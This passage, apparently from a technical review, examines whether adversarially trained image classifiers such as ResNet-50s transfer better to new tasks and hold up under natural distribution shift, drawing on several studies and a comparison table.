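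$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\; -\langle \beta, \hat\mu_t\rangle + \epsilon\|\beta\|_2$$

If μ̂_t is longer than ε, the solution is the same as before. If it is shorter, the solution is zero and the task drops out.

Suppose there are 400 features, 100 examples per task and noise of variance 1. Averaging a task's examples leaves a noise vector of length about 2. If the task's signal has length 10, the average points almost exactly in the true direction (cosine 0.98). If the signal has length 1, the cosine is only 0.45 and most of the average is noise. Ordinary training scales both averages to length 1 and gives them equal weight when it estimates B. Adversarial training with a budget of 5 discards the weak task and keeps the strong one, so its estimate of B is less noisy.

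Deng and colleagues prove that adversarial training helps when tasks differ in signal strength, and that it cannot help when all tasks have equal signal strength and no other special structure. The benefit can occur even if accuracy on the source tasks falls, which matches the puzzle. But their model is very different from a ResNet. ImageNet is a single task with 1,000 classes, and it isn't clear what would correspond to the weak tasks. The model also doesn't explain why the same network transfers better to CIFAR-10 but worse to pets.

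Terzi and colleagues suggested in 2021 that adversarial training makes a network's features more transferable by reducing the information they hold about the input. However, Salman and colleagues note that one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features but not from an ordinary network's. If both are right, "less information" must mean something narrower than discarding what the picture looks like, perhaps less sensitivity to small details.

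### Detection, segmentation and newer networks

The evidence is more mixed beyond classification. Salman and colleagues used ResNet-50s as the starting point for object detection and for instance segmentation, which outlines each object. The best adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one on every benchmark. But on one benchmark they compared twelve adversarially trained networks with a single ordinary one, and on COCO, a standard detection dataset, an older set of ordinary ResNet-50 weights did marginally better than their best network.

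Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fine-tuned four of the same l2-trained ResNet-50s, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, for detection on COCO and for labelling every pixel on ADE20K. Larger budgets gave lower scores on clean images. They then added the usual fifteen synthetic corruptions and measured the relative drop:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

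The network trained at 0.1 had the smallest drop on ImageNet but the largest on both downstream tasks. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness carry over.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements allow, because on the downstream tasks the drop was smaller for the more heavily trained networks. But a worse model can have a smaller relative drop, which is the same weakness as in the ObjectNet comparison. With invented numbers, a detector that falls from 40 to 24 drops by 40% and one that falls from 35 to 23 drops by 34%, but the first is better on both clean and corrupted images. The experiment shows that the ranking on corrupted ImageNet photographs did not hold after fine-tuning. It doesn't establish whether adversarial training helps, and it didn't test natural shift.

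Yamada and Otani's clearest result is that architecture affected robustness to corruption. After full fine-tuning, an ordinary small Swin Transformer lost less performance under corruption than ResNet-50s trained with augmentations designed for robustness. With the pretrained layers frozen, noise lowered the Swin's ADE20K score by 14%, compared with 20% for the best-known augmentation recipe they tried and 49% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They did not test adversarially trained transformers.

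*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes transformers and modern pretraining. It found that adversarial pretraining helps mainly when fine-tuning is brief or restricted to the last layer, but this finding is based on only five adversarially trained networks. Adversarial pretraining also brought limited returns in larger architectures, whereas Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that its advantage grew with width. The study is not a replication of the 2020 work, because its fine-tuning is also adversarial and its scores include accuracy under attack. A comparison of clean transfer in current transformers with and without adversarial pretraining still seems to be missing.

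### Labels make transfer a different problem

Think of a classifier as a feature extractor g followed by a last layer h. Under a natural shift, the network keeps the last layer it learned on ImageNet, h_S. In fixed-feature transfer, labelled images from the target T are used to fit a new one, h_T. The two accuracies are

$$\text{shift: } \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[h_S(g(x))=y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{transfer: } \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[h_T(g(x))=y\big]$$

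When the classes are the same, the original final layer, h_S, is one of the possible results of training a new one. With enough labels, transfer accuracy is therefore roughly an upper limit on accuracy under shift. Better features can raise this limit without changing accuracy under shift.

A feature can transfer perfectly even if the original classifier fails under a distribution shift. Suppose a feature is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs on ImageNet, and the last layer separates them at 0.5. A new camera adds 2 to the feature, so cats score 2 and dogs score 3. The old layer labels everything a dog and gets half the pictures right (if cats and dogs are equally common). A handful of labelled pictures from the new camera is enough to move the threshold to 2.5 and classify every picture correctly.

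Most transfer tasks don't share ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet classifier can't be tested on them without fine-tuning. Stylised ImageNet does share them, and Utrera and colleagues tested an l2 adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on it both ways. Without fine-tuning, the adversarially trained network scored 20.1% and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on stylised images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%. The adversarially trained network therefore did better both under the shift and in transfer, and fine-tuning widened its lead from 9 points to 28. But stylised images are a synthetic shift that removes texture, which is close to the best case for adversarial training.

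The ranking reverses on an ordinary natural shift. Utrera and colleagues' four ResNet-50s appear to be the ones in Taori and colleagues' testbed, because the clean accuracies agree to two decimals and the adversarially trained weights come from the same public release. Their transfer results can therefore be compared with the earlier ImageNetV2 estimates, although the l2 network's estimate comes from the accuracy trend alone.

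| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2, estimated | CIFAR-10 with 1,600 labels | SVHN with 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 63% | 79.7% | 62.1% |
| l2 budget 3 | 57.9% | 45% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| l∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4% | 50% | 83.5% | 75.2% |
| l∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9% | 38% | 81.1% | 76.8% |

Every adversarially trained network transfers better than the ordinary one on these two tasks, but is much less accurate on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes. Using the transfer results to judge robustness to natural shift would therefore lead to the wrong choice of network for ImageNetV2.

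Better transfer implies that the features contain information about the new task that a network can learn to use from a few labels. For a practitioner who can label a few hundred images from the new source, that may matter more than accuracy without labels. But the labelled images still have to resemble the ones the network will later classify. Moayeri and colleagues' Waterbirds test transferred networks to a new task and then changed the image backgrounds. Even with a last layer trained for the task, the l2 adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary one when the backgrounds changed.
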